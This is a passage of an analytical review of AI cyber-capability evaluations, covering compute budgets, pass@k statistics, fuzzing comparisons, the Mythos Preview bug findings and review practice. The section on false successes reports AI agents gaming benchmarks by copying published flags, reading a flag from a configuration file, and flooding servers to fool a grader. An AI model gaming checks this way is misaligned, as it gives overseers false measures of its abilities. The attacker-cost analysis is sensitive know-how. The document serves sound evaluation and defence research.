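"The same budget" can mean several things, because an evaluation uses compute in several ways. The model uses some at every step to reason about what to do next. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) allowed up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning per step in its main tests, and set a separate limit of 5 to 30 million tokens for the whole run. Raising the whole-run limit lets an agent take more steps, but doesn't let it reason longer at each one. Evaluators can also start more independent runs, or save time, though not necessarily money, by having several agents work in parallel and share what they find.

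*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes adaptation-time compute, which is used before the attack, from deployment-time compute, which the agent uses on the target itself. AgentFlow's search for a better harness uses adaptation-time compute. An attacker can reuse a good harness on many targets, which spreads the compute used to find it across them. Ranking a project's files by how likely they are to contain bugs helps only with that project.

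One long run and ten short ones can give different results even when they use the same total number of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two on tasks outside security, counting a task as solved if any run succeeded. On difficult exam questions, ten short runs raised the average score from 42% to 61%. On the command-line tasks of TerminalBench, they raised it only from 66% to 72%, and only when the total budget was above about 5 million tokens. Below that, each short run ended too early to make useful progress. Opus 4.6 did worse on TerminalBench with ten short runs than with one long one.

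### The chance of at least one success

If each run succeeds with probability *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* runs is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A model with a 0.1% chance of success per run looks incapable in an ordinary test. Over 1,000 runs, its chance of succeeding at least once is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. Reaching 95% takes about 3,000 runs.

Evaluators call this quantity pass@k. They don't know *p*, so they have to estimate pass@k from a limited number of runs. The obvious method is to put the observed success rate into the formula, but this gives an answer that is too low on average. Wei and colleagues use an unbiased estimator, which they credit to Chen and colleagues (2021). If *c* of *n* runs succeeded, then

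$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

One estimate of pass@*k* is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain at least one success. With one success in ten runs, half of the possible groups of five include the successful run, so this estimate of pass@5 is 50%. Using the observed 10% success rate to calculate 1 − (1 − 0.1)^5 gives 41%.

The estimator works only for *k* up to *n*, so ten runs can't give an estimate of pass@1,000. Ten failures in a row are also weak evidence that a model can't do something, because they are compatible with a success rate as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% would take about 3,000 failures in a row.

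Evaluators also have to calculate pass@k for each task before averaging. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each task in one half of a benchmark and no chance on the rest. Its average success rate is 10%, and putting that average into the pass@k formula gives a pass@10 of 65%. The true pass@10 is 45%, because more runs won't solve the tasks the model has no chance on.

A high pass@k is useful to an attacker who can tell which attempt succeeded and can tolerate the failed ones. Wei and colleagues distinguish targets that an attacker can reset, such as a copy of a program on the attacker's own computer, from targets that remember earlier attempts, such as a login page that locks an account. For the second kind, they set *k* to 1.

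### What the OpenBSD search cost

In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues described a search for bugs in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The search used about 1,000 runs of Claude Mythos Preview and cost under $20,000 in total. The most serious result was a 27-year-old bug that lets an attacker crash a machine over the network, found in a run that cost under $50.

The $50 figure covers only the successful run, which a buyer could not have identified in advance. Carlini and colleagues say the figure makes sense only in hindsight. The average run cost under $20, so a buyer with $50 could have paid for two or three. If each run had a 0.1% chance of finding the bug, the buyer's chance would have been about 0.3%.

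The $20,000 also paid for several dozen other findings. If there were 40, the average cost was at most $500 each. That kind of average suits a defender who wants to fix as many bugs as possible, but an attacker who needs one bug this serious should expect to pay for most of the search.

One success in 1,000 runs is too few to conclude that Mythos Preview had a 0.1% chance per run. The 95% interval for that chance is about 0.003% to 0.56%, so the chance that another 1,000 runs would find the bug could be anywhere from 3% to over 99%.

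The runs also had different chances of finding a given bug, because Carlini and colleagues asked each agent to focus on a different file. An agent looking at a file of constants, for example, has practically no chance of finding a flaw in the networking code. The model had first rated every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting bugs, and the agents started with the highest-rated files.

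Suppose that each of the 1,000 runs covered a different file, and that only the run on the file containing the bug could find it, with a 63% chance. The search as a whole would then have the same 63% chance as 1,000 identical runs at 0.1% each. But the model in the file-by-file search usually finds the bug when it looks in the right file and spends most of the budget on other files, whereas the model in the identical runs almost always misses the bug and succeeds through repetition. Another 1,000 identical runs would raise the chance to 86%, while 1,000 runs on new files would add nothing for this bug. Running the model 20 times on the file that contained the bug would show which case is closer to the truth.

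The cost of the runs also leaves out the people who check the results. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, include them in the cost of a confirmed bug:

$$\text{cost per confirmed bug} = \frac{C_G + C_V}{N_c \cdot \pi_s}$$

$C_G$ is the cost of generating reports, including tokens and tools, and $C_V$ is the cost of validating them. $N_c$ is the number of reports and $\pi_s$ is the share that are real vulnerabilities. If $20,000 of runs produces 100 reports, half of them real, each confirmed bug costs $400 before validation. If an expert spends three hours on every report at $100 an hour, the cost per confirmed bug rises to $1,000. A good oracle reduces this work, so a system that produces fewer but better-tested reports can be cheaper overall even if its runs cost more.

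### How scores rise with the budget

Until late 2025, evaluators had some reason to stop runs early, because most models soon got stuck and extra tokens didn't help. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports that this had changed. AISI gave agents up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, gave them up to 1,000 turns on its own tasks. These limits were 10 to 50 times higher than usual. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

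AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Gains therefore continue for a long time but require increasingly large budgets. In AISI's example, a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. If the same trend continued, the next 25 points would require more than a billion tokens per attempt.

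McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, later analysed ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with five runs per task. They recorded when each run first succeeded, so they could calculate the score at every smaller budget from the same runs. At 50 million tokens, all ten models were still improving by at least one percentage point for each tenfold increase in budget, so the scores at that limit underestimate what the models could do with more. On the cyber range "The Last Ones", which allowed 100 million tokens, three of five models were still improving at the limit. The oldest, Sonnet 4.5, had stopped improving at a low level, and Mythos Preview had levelled off after completing most of the steps.

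A token limit affects long tasks most. AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises roughly with the time a skilled person needs. With a budget below 30 million tokens, no model completed "The Last Ones", which would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI also estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model can complete 80% of the time. For the best models, the estimate was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million.

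The 14-hour figure is rough, because AISI had earlier put the longest task in this suite at 12 hours. AISI had also found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks with only 2.5 million tokens, so the tasks may be too short to measure how much the strongest models gain from a larger budget.

Newer models generally gain more from extra tokens than older ones. Among models released over the previous year, AISI's estimated trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. An evaluator who compares two generations of models with a small token budget may therefore underestimate the improvement. All the models in AISI's comparison ran in the same type of harness, which suggests that using a long run well depends partly on the model. But AISI says it can't measure precisely how much the harness contributes.

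### What an attacker can do with $36

Wei and colleagues tested how much an attacker could improve a weak agent with very little compute. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model, on capture-the-flag challenges from a competition for high school students. They used 54 challenges for development and 36 others for testing. The original agent solved 58% of the test challenges on average in a single attempt of up to 20 rounds.

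They then tried five improvements: more attempts, more rounds per attempt, rewriting the prompt after each failure, training the model on its own successful runs, and searching for a better harness. The attacker had eight hours on one H100 GPU, which cost less than $36, and no outside help, such as a stronger model. The best method raised the score by more than 40% relative to the original, to at least 81%.

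Rewriting the prompt worked best. After a failed attempt, the model read the record of what had gone wrong and added guidance to the prompt for the next attempt. These attempts aren't independent, so the pass@k formula doesn't apply, and Wei and colleagues counted the solved tasks directly. Plain repetition also helped, but less for the same compute. An evaluator who reports only pass@k from identical runs can therefore underestimate an attacker who learns from failures.

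Part of the gain comes from comparing one attempt with several. That comparison is fair for challenges that an attacker can reset, but the result doesn't carry over to a live network, where the first failure may raise an alarm. The test set was also fairly easy, and so small that an increase from 58% to 81% is about eight more challenges.

The researchers fine-tuned the model on just 33 successful runs. A short round of training improved its results on the test challenges, but longer training made its attempts more alike, which lowered its score when it had many tries. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the results are for a new model, even though the cost was small enough to count as part of an attacker's budget.

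### When more compute finds nothing

More compute doesn't always help. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* describes a test of Jazzer, a fuzzer for Java programs, on 54 known vulnerabilities in 22 projects. Jazzer had three processor cores for 12 hours per fuzz driver in the standard setup, and 50 cores for 24 hours in the large one. It reached the vulnerable code in 26 cases with the standard setup and 29 with the large one, but triggered eight vulnerabilities in each.

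Half of the targets reached 95% of their final code coverage within 15 minutes. Many of the remaining vulnerabilities required an input with a precise structure, such as a valid archive containing a particular kind of file path, which random changes are very unlikely to produce.

Team Atlanta then combined the standard Jazzer setup with AI agents that read the code and wrote inputs for it. This system, Gondar, triggered 26 to 41 of the vulnerabilities, depending on the model. *Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) reports the experiment and its costs.

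| System | Total cost | Vulnerabilities triggered, of 54 | Average cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jazzer, standard | $98 | 8 | $12 |
| Jazzer, large | $3,264 | 8 | $408 |
| Gondar with GPT-OSS-120B | $148 | 29 | $5 |
| Gondar with GLM-5 | $392 | 35 | $11 |
| Gondar with GPT-5 | $2,429 | 37 | $66 |
| Gondar with Gemini 2.5 Pro | $3,051 | 41 | $74 |

The standard fuzzer costs less per vulnerability found than Gondar with GPT-5, but it misses 46 of the 54 vulnerabilities, and spending more on it doesn't help. The averages also don't show what the last few finds cost. Replacing GLM-5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro yields six more vulnerabilities for an extra $2,659, or about $443 each. Team Atlanta built the benchmark itself, and it covers the 12 types of vulnerability that Gondar supports, so the agents' advantage could be smaller on other bugs. This limitation doesn't affect the comparison between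 the two Jazzer setups.

In an earlier study, *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) found that the computing needed to find new bugs grows quickly even when extra computing helps. They ran two fuzzers on almost 300 programs for a total of more than four CPU-years. A fuzzer finds the same bugs in half the time with twice as many machines, but finding each additional bug in the same time requires multiplying the number of machines again. Böhme and Falk simulated the extra machines by speeding up the recorded runs, which assumes that machines can share discoveries instantly, so more machines would be needed in practice.

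They explain the pattern by adding up the chance of finding each bug at least once:

$$S(n) = \sum_{i=1}^{S} \big[1 - (1 - p_i)^n\big]$$

Here *n* is the number of inputs, *S* is the number of bugs and $p_i$ is the chance that one random input triggers bug *i*. Suppose a program has three bugs, and a random input has a one in a thousand chance of triggering the first, one in a million for the second and one in a billion for the third. A few thousand inputs will probably find the first bug. Each further bug takes about a thousand times as many inputs as the one before.

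The same formula may explain why AISI's scores rise by a similar amount with each doubling of the budget. If a set of tasks ranges widely in difficulty, each doubling lets the model solve a few more. The slope would then depend on which tasks the evaluators chose as well as on the model. The formula also explains Jazzer's result, since trying 33 times as many inputs makes little difference when each has a one-in-a-trillion chance of triggering the bug. The agents in Gondar helped because they raised that chance.

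### What to hold equal

Which of two agents looks better can depend on whether an evaluator gives them equal tokens, time or money. Suppose a cheap agent has a 5% chance of success per run, and each run takes 4 million tokens, 30 minutes and $1. An expensive agent has a 50% chance, and each run takes 20 million tokens, five hours and $20. The table compares one run of the expensive agent with as many runs of the cheap one as the same budget allows.

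| What both agents get | Runs of the cheap agent | Chance for the cheap agent | Chance for the expensive agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 1 | 5% | 50% |
| 20 million tokens | 5 | 23% | 50% |
| Five hours, one run at a time | 10 | 40% | 50% |
| $20 | 20 | 64% | 50% |

Giving each system the same number of attempts favours those that do more in each one, for instance by running many agents. This is still the right comparison if the attacker gets only one try. An equal time limit favours fast models and systems that can work in parallel, and this comparison matters when defenders may notice the attack or patch the flaw. The ranking may also reverse if the runs continue for longer, as it can in fuzzing.

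Giving every model the same number of tokens favours models whose tokens cost more. AISI estimated in July 2026 that a 100-million-token range run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could have made about 70 with DeepSeek. The harness also affects the price of a token. According to Pesoli and colleagues, Anthropic charges $5 per million tokens that Opus 4.6 reads and $25 per million it writes, so 100 million would cost at least $500 at full price. AISI's $85 figure is probably so much lower because providers charge less for text that the model has recently processed, and an agent resends the record of its run at every step. A harness that keeps rewriting that record could lose the discount.

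Giving each system the same dollar budget comes closest to an attacker's real constraint, but it favours whoever gets the lowest prices. An attacker who owns hardware or has stolen access to a model pays something quite different from the listed rate. The result also depends on the limit set for each run. Irregular calculates cost per success by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. This cost falls and then rises as the limit increases, because very short runs almost never succeed and much of the money in very long runs is spent on agents that have already gone wrong. Comparing two systems at the same limit may therefore test one near its lowest cost per success and the other far from it.

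A curve of success against budget is more informative than a score at one budget. If one system is ahead at every budget, the choice of budget doesn't change which system comes out ahead. If the curves cross, readers can check which system is ahead at the budget that concerns them. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models over the same wide range of budgets, and Wei and colleagues want evaluators to keep increasing the budget until the score levels off.

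Even an accurate curve of success rate against dollars spent goes out of date when prices fall. Suppose each run costs $20 and has a 0.1% chance of success. An attacker with $2,000 can afford 100 runs and has about a 10% chance of at least one success. If the price per run falls to $2, the same $2,000 buys 1,000 runs and the chance rises to about 63%, although the model and harness are the same.

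Cheaper models of similar ability have the same effect. On AISI's shorter tasks, DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier. On tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. The saving didn't extend to long attacks, since DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far as the older Sonnet 4.5 on "The Last Ones". If evaluators publish the number of runs, the tokens per run and the date of the prices, readers can recalculate the cost later.

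## What hints, tools and checks contribute

Anthropic's search of OpenBSD took about 1,000 runs because nobody knew where to look. Someone who already knows where the bug is can show a model only the faulty function for a fraction of a cent. In April 2026, two security companies tested whether other models could reproduce Claude Mythos Preview's best-known finds. They reached nearly opposite conclusions, mainly because they gave the models different amounts of help.

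### Two companies, the same two bugs

AISLE sells an AI system that finds and fixes vulnerabilities. Its founder, Fort, describes in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* giving eight cheap models, most of them open-weight, only the functions that contained two bugs Anthropic had publicised. The first bug is in the FreeBSD operating system, where a function copies data from a network packet into a space that may be too small. The prompt described the data as coming from the network, with a length set by the packet. Each model answered once, without tools, and all eight found the overflow.

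The second is the OpenBSD bug, which depends on a comparison that gives the wrong answer when two numbers are very far apart. AISLE prompted the models to consider how such comparisons behave when the numbers wrap around. Even with that hint, only GPT-OSS-120b recovered the full chain of errors, and one model classified the code as secure.

After publication, a reader pointed out that one of the models also reported a vulnerability in the repaired FreeBSD function. Fort then showed six models both versions, three times each. They flagged the vulnerable version in all 18 trials, but also flagged the repaired one in 12 of 18. At those rates, a model that read 1,000 functions, one of them vulnerable, would flag that one and about 666 others. The false positive rate on ordinary code is probably lower, because the repaired function looks almost the same as the vulnerable one. Even so, a correct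 flag is weak evidence of a model's ability to find vulnerabilities unless false flags are also counted.

In a harder test, described in *Needles and haystacks* (2026), the code-scanning company Semgrep gave five models the whole file containing each bug and simply asked them to find the vulnerability. It then repeated the test with only the faulty function. Each model had eight tries at each task. The table counts the tries in which a model's main finding identified the right function and either at least two of the three parts of the OpenBSD bug or part of the mechanism of the FreeBSD bug.

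| Model | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6-plus | 1 | 8 | 0 | 6 |

The fifth model, DeepSeek R1, is harder to score because it sometimes described the OpenBSD bug correctly and then concluded that the code was safe. For the other four, narrowing the code from a file to a function raised the success rate from 3 of 64 tries to 44 of 64.

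Semgrep concludes that no model found either bug without "extremely revealing hints", but that conclusion depends on its strict scoring. To get full marks on FreeBSD, a model had to name either the limit on the packet's data or the 304-byte overflow that limit allows. By AISLE's looser standard, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 recognised the FreeBSD bug every time they saw the function alone, and GPT-5.4 found it twice when given the whole file. On OpenBSD, the part the models nearly always missed appears to be the wraparound, which AISLE's prompt had pointed out.

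Neither company's test included Mythos Preview, so neither measured its lead over the other models. Eight failures in a row are also compatible with a success rate as high as 31% per try.

The models in AISLE's test did not have to exploit anything either. Fort told them which of FreeBSD's defences were missing and asked how an attack might work. Several produced plausible plans, but nobody tested them. Carlini and colleagues mention that an independent company got Opus 4.6 to exploit the FreeBSD bug with human guidance. Mythos Preview exploited it without guidance, so for exploitation the hint that mattered may have been an expert's advice during the attack.

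### A scanner that reads every file

AISLE's next test removed the location hint. Fort's *System Over Model* presents nano-analyzer, a simple harness that sends every file in a project through the same steps. A model first writes a security briefing on the file. A second call looks for bugs, using examples of common memory errors. Further calls, which can search the rest of the code, challenge each finding, and a final call decides whether to keep it. The model never runs the program.

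Fort first tried the scanner on the 1,653-line file that contains the FreeBSD bug. Three of the models had also taken the earlier test, three times on each version of the code.

| Three models, nine tries | Function alone, one question | Whole file, in the scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged the vulnerable code | 9 | 6 |
| Flagged the repaired code | 4 | 1 |

The scanner missed the bug more often and raised fewer false alarms. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the checking steps, because the amount of code and the prompts changed too. Fort also counted only false alarms about this bug, and the scanner may have raised others in the same file.

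Semgrep and AISLE both tested GPT-5.4 on the same file. The model identified the bug in two of eight tries with Semgrep's simple prompt and in all three with AISLE's scanner. With so few tries, chance could explain the difference (*p* is about 0.06), and the companies also scored the tries differently. Still, the result is consistent with a better harness replacing some of the hint.

Fort then ran the scanner on the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, using GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model of that generation. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic checks. Fort examined the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores, with help from coding assistants. Some were real, including one that a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed and a 26-year-old memory error that the security team was still investigating. AISLE's scans and tests that weekend cost a total of under $100 in model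 fees.

This is good evidence that a very cheap model can find unknown bugs when the harness makes it scan all the code. However, Fort does not say how many of the 30 to 40 were false, or claim that the scanner found the OpenBSD bug. Fort also expects the scanner to miss most of the OpenSSL vulnerabilities that AISLE's full system found earlier.

### The developer who committed the bug

Niels Provos committed the faulty OpenBSD code in 1998. On the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, he describes using older models to find the bug again. In the first attempt, a harness called IronCurtain ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the old source code. The agent could not start an OpenBSD machine inside its container, so it only read the code. It identified the bug but produced no proof.

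Provos then used Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, steering it by hand. The model wrote a small fuzzer for the one function, and within seconds the fuzzer found the trigger, a window of two sequence numbers out of 4.3 billion. The model then built a test that reliably crashed a running OpenBSD machine.

Provos knew about the bug and chose the code, so this is evidence about recognising and reproducing a bug. After Provos improved the prompts and record-keeping, the harness ran searches without steering and found new bugs in widely used projects. In one of these searches, the open-weight GLM-5.1 found an 18-year-old flaw. A smaller model could not operate the harness.

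| Test | What the system received | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| AISLE, single functions | The faulty function, with context or hints | Can a model recognise the bug? |
| Semgrep, single functions | The faulty function | Can a model recognise the bug? |
| Semgrep, whole files | The right file | Can a model find the bug within a file? |
| AISLE, kernel scan | About 35,000 files | Can a cheap model in this harness find new bugs? |
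| Provos, OpenBSD | The old code and manual steering | Can older models recognise and reproduce the bug? |
| Anthropic, FreeBSD | The kernel's source code and a request for exploits | Can Mythos Preview find and exploit a bug? |

### What tools add

Provos's two attempts informally show what an agent gains from being able to run code. If a live machine could process 1,000 test packets a second, trying all 4.3 billion sequence numbers would take about 50 days. The fuzzer needed only seconds because it called the function directly. A debugger helps the model correct a wrong guess after a failed attempt, and a memory-error detector reveals illegal accesses that might otherwise have no visible effect.

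Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) gives similar evidence from a much larger project. Mozilla's early experiments, in which models such as GPT-4 only read the code, produced too many false reports to be practical. Its later harness let agents write and run test cases, so they could dismiss suspected bugs they could not reproduce. But the models had also improved a great deal by then, and Mozilla credits both changes. To separate the two effects, someone would have to run a current model on the same files without letting it execute anything.

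Measuring a tool's contribution by removing it is difficult. An agent that still has a compiler can write its own fuzzer, as Opus 4.6 did, so removing the ready-made fuzzer measures only the work that fuzzer saves. The memory-error detector often serves as both a tool and the oracle. Evaluators should take it away from the agent but keep it for scoring, or they will change the standard of proof along with the tools. The agent also needs the same budget with and without the tool.

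The test set should include repaired programs as well as vulnerable ones, so that false reports can be measured too. Suppose an agent finds 30 real bugs and files three false reports when it can run its targets, but finds 28 real bugs and files 40 false reports when it can't. If a benchmark counted only the real bugs, the measured benefit of execution would be two more bugs, and its main benefit, 37 fewer false reports, would be left out.

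### Targets with their defences removed

Evaluators can also make a task easier by changing the target. The 181 Firefox exploits in Anthropic's comparison of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 attacked a program that imitates one Firefox process but lacks the browser's sandbox. In the real browser, the sandbox confines an attacker who has taken over the process that displays a web page, and the attacker would usually need a second vulnerability to escape.

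Some of Mozilla's tests cover only the second half of this attack. They assume that an attacker already controls the sandboxed process, and they allow the model to rewrite the parts of Firefox that run inside it. A model that succeeds at the first half 70% of the time and at the second half 10% of the time would complete the whole attack about 7% of the time, because the chances multiply. The true figure could be lower, since a real first exploit may give less control than the second test assumes. Carlini and colleagues describe browser exploits that escape the sandbox, in at least one case with researchers working alongside the model, but they give no success rate for complete attacks.

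Anthropic's Linux results also depend on the conditions. The two exploits it explains in detail need a network-administration permission that most hardened machines disable, although Anthropic says it has others that need no special permission. Both attacks used known bugs. The model chose 40 bugs from a list of 100 and exploited more than half of those, or over 20% of the whole list. The kernel's defences prevented the model from exploiting any new kernel bugs that an attacker could trigger remotely, despite several thousand scans.

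Sometimes a target is easy even though the evaluator hasn't changed it. Carlini and colleagues note that none of the usual protections against this type of overflow applied to the faulty FreeBSD function. An evaluation that doesn't report such conditions can mislead as badly as MemLock's unreported stack limit did in fuzzing. For exploits, the clearest approach is to rerun the successful attacks with the defences on, as ExploitGym does.

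### Which bugs a program can check

Most of Anthropic's published searches focused on memory errors, partly because they are easy to verify. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs that Opus 4.6 had found, and Mozilla confirmed them all. A memory-error detector makes results like this possible by filtering out the model's mistakes before anyone sees them.

Logic flaws are harder to check than memory bugs. A login page that accepts the wrong password doesn't crash or touch forbidden memory. It does what its code tells it to do, so recognizing the flaw requires knowing what the page is for. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview also finds logic flaws, but acknowledge that they lose their nearly perfect check for these. The perfect record on 112 memory bugs therefore can't be assumed to hold for logic flaws.

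This could matter a great deal in practice. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data-transfer program and library that runs on billions of devices. He writes in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* that a memory-safe programming language would probably have prevented only 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities that curl had confirmed in 2026 by mid-November. A memory-error detector can't be expected to catch most of the other 67, even though curl is written in C, a language known for memory errors.

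A detector also can't measure how serious a bug is, so Anthropic hired security experts to review the model's reports by hand. Their severity ratings matched the model's in 89% of 198 reports and were within one level in 98%. On this basis, Carlini and colleagues expected their unreviewed findings to include over a thousand additional critical vulnerabilities.

That extrapolation requires the 198 reports to be typical, but Anthropic sent its most severe findings to the reviewers first. Exact agreement is also easy to reach when most reports get the same rating. Suppose the model and the reviewers each rated 90% of the reports "high" and the rest "critical", choosing at random. They would still agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect, would then be

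$$\kappa = \frac{0.89 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.39$$

This is far less impressive than 89%, though the real value could be much higher. A table of the two sets of ratings would show whether it is.

### What maintainers said

The curl maintainers have judged several batches of AI reports and agreed with them much less often. In May 2026, someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned curl for the project. The scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and the curl team accepted one, of low severity (Stenberg, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, 2026).

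| Scan of curl | Reported vulnerabilities | Accepted | Ordinary bugs | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 | 36 | 4 |

The November figures come from Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. OSS Scanner is a free service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects, and Stenberg did not know which model it used. The scanner rated 44 findings low and one medium. The curl team rated five of them low and decided that the other 40 were not vulnerabilities, so the ratings matched on only four of the 45 (9%). Yet 41 of the reports (91%) described real problems. Stenberg concludes that the reports are of high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". The curl team had recently raised its standard for a low-severity vulnerability, so it might have accepted more of these reports as vulnerabilities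 a few months earlier.

Mozilla, by contrast, fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, and credits Mythos Preview with 271 of them. It rated 180 of the 271 as high severity. Mozilla bases these ratings on the type of crash and generally does not build an exploit to check, because it assumes that an attacker could exploit any such memory error with enough effort. This rule is sensible for deciding what to fix, but it means that a "high" rating indicates only possible danger. The curl team instead reclassifies far-fetched problems as ordinary bugs.

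The projects also differ in almost everything else that affects the result, so neither case can show how good the model is on its own. Firefox is a huge program that runs code from untrusted websites, while curl has about 176,000 lines of code. Mozilla spent months building a harness around its own fuzzing system, and more than 100 people contributed code to the effort. The curl team received one report from an outsider's scan. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl, according to Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), so the easier bugs were gone.

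The order of the scans also affects a later comparison. In August 2026, Stenberg reported that Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security could find nothing more in curl. AISLE then sent 29 reports, and curl's team accepted six as low-severity vulnerabilities within days. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) presents this as a score of six to zero. AISLE's system did find bugs that the other two had missed. But curl had already fixed the bugs those two had found earlier, and the comparison did not equalise compute or run the systems in the opposite order.

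A scan that finds no bugs is weak evidence that none remain. Stenberg's *Tag Archives* (2026) records that curl's October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, including only the third high-severity one since 2021.

### How people change the count

A headline count of vulnerabilities depends on which stage of review it comes from. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and had manually reviewed about 6,000. A company could accurately publish the number of candidates, the number its reviewers accepted or the number maintainers fixed. Only the number fixed includes the judgement of maintainers, who know the software and have no interest in a high count.

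Duplicates matter at each stage. Mozilla checks new findings against known bugs before counting them. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) attributes many duplicates to several people running the same tools. When two systems find the same bug, the first to report it usually gets the credit. CVE counts, already a poor measure in fuzzing, also depend on how each project assigns CVE numbers. Mozilla grouped 316 internally found Firefox bugs under three CVE numbers, while curl gave each of AISLE's six findings its own.

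Human reviewers can also limit the result. If they have time for 40 reports, they will confirm two bugs when 5% of the reports they receive are real and 20 when 50% are real. A harness that sorts its findings better can therefore raise the published count tenfold without finding any more bugs. The reviewers' skill also matters, because an expert may turn a vague warning into a confirmed vulnerability. To credit the model fairly, a reader needs to know how many findings the reviewers examined, how they chose them and how much they contributed to the results.

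### Successes that should not count

Even an automatic oracle can count cheating as success. In late 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used a language model to search the records of its past evaluations for cheating, and people checked the successful cases that the model identified. On Cybench, agents with internet access had found published solutions to the challenges and copied the flag. CAISI found three such cases for GPT-5, one for the older o3 and none for the other models it checked. It also found that a configuration file on the test machine contained one of the flags.

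On CVE-Bench, the agent has to exploit a specific known vulnerability, and the grader checks the target server for a specified effect, such as a failure to respond. Some agents flooded the server with data until it stopped responding, and the grader recorded a success even though they had never used the vulnerability. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic found such shortcuts, often on the same few tasks.

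CAISI considers successful cheating fairly rare on most of its benchmarks, and failed attempts much more common. But even rare cases affect small benchmarks, where one false success adds 2.5 percentage points to the score on a single run of Cybench's 40 tasks and 6.7 points on a run of 15 tasks. The error can also favour stronger models, which find more shortcuts because they are better at searching and experimenting, and so exaggerate the improvement from one generation to the next. CAISI's search may have missed some cases, so its counts are better treated as minimums.

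In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) argue that this problem is especially serious in security because the skill under test is finding unexpected ways into a system. They recommend treating the benchmark itself as a system the agent may attack. Its files, grader and container should then be harder to break than the target. If the target is a carefully tested cryptographic library and the container is an ordinary one, the easiest route to a high score may be through the container.

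They also describe a failure that involves no cheating. An agent writes a fuzz driver with a memory error in it, the driver crashes, and the grader credits the agent with a bug in the target. A memory-error detector would correctly report the crash as real, but the bug is in the agent's own code. Evaluators can catch this by running the agent's input on a clean copy of the target, with a fuzz driver that the agent did not write.

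To detect deliberate shortcuts, Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest hiding random strings, called canaries, in places that an agent doesn't need to read to solve the task. If a string turns up in the agent's output, the score is unreliable. Evaluators can also tell an agent to cheat and see whether it succeeds within a fixed budget, such as $10,000. A failed attempt doesn't prove that the benchmark is secure, but it is evidence that cheating is less likely in runs that cost much less. Canaries would not have caught the agents that read Cybench solutions on public websites, so evaluators still need to restrict internet access and read the run logs.

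If evaluators leave a false success in the results, they overstate the agent's capability. Scoring it as a failure may understate that capability, because an agent that took a shortcut might have solved the task properly if the shortcut had not been there. The best correction is to close the loophole and rerun the task for every model in the comparison.

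## A reporting standard for AI cyber evaluations

Readers can account for a hint, an extra attempt or a false success only if the evaluator reports it, and many evaluators don't. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) examined eight papers that introduced benchmarks for AI agents and found that none reported the cost of running the models or fully specified the harness and test environment. Fuzzing researchers have spent years working out what an evaluation should report, and most of their rules apply to evaluations of AI agents with some changes.

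### Fuzzing rules for AI agents

| Fuzzing rule | Counterpart for an AI agent | Does the rule carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: compare with the fuzzer that the new one extends | The earlier model in the same harness, and the new model in a minimal harness | Whole, while the earlier model is still available |
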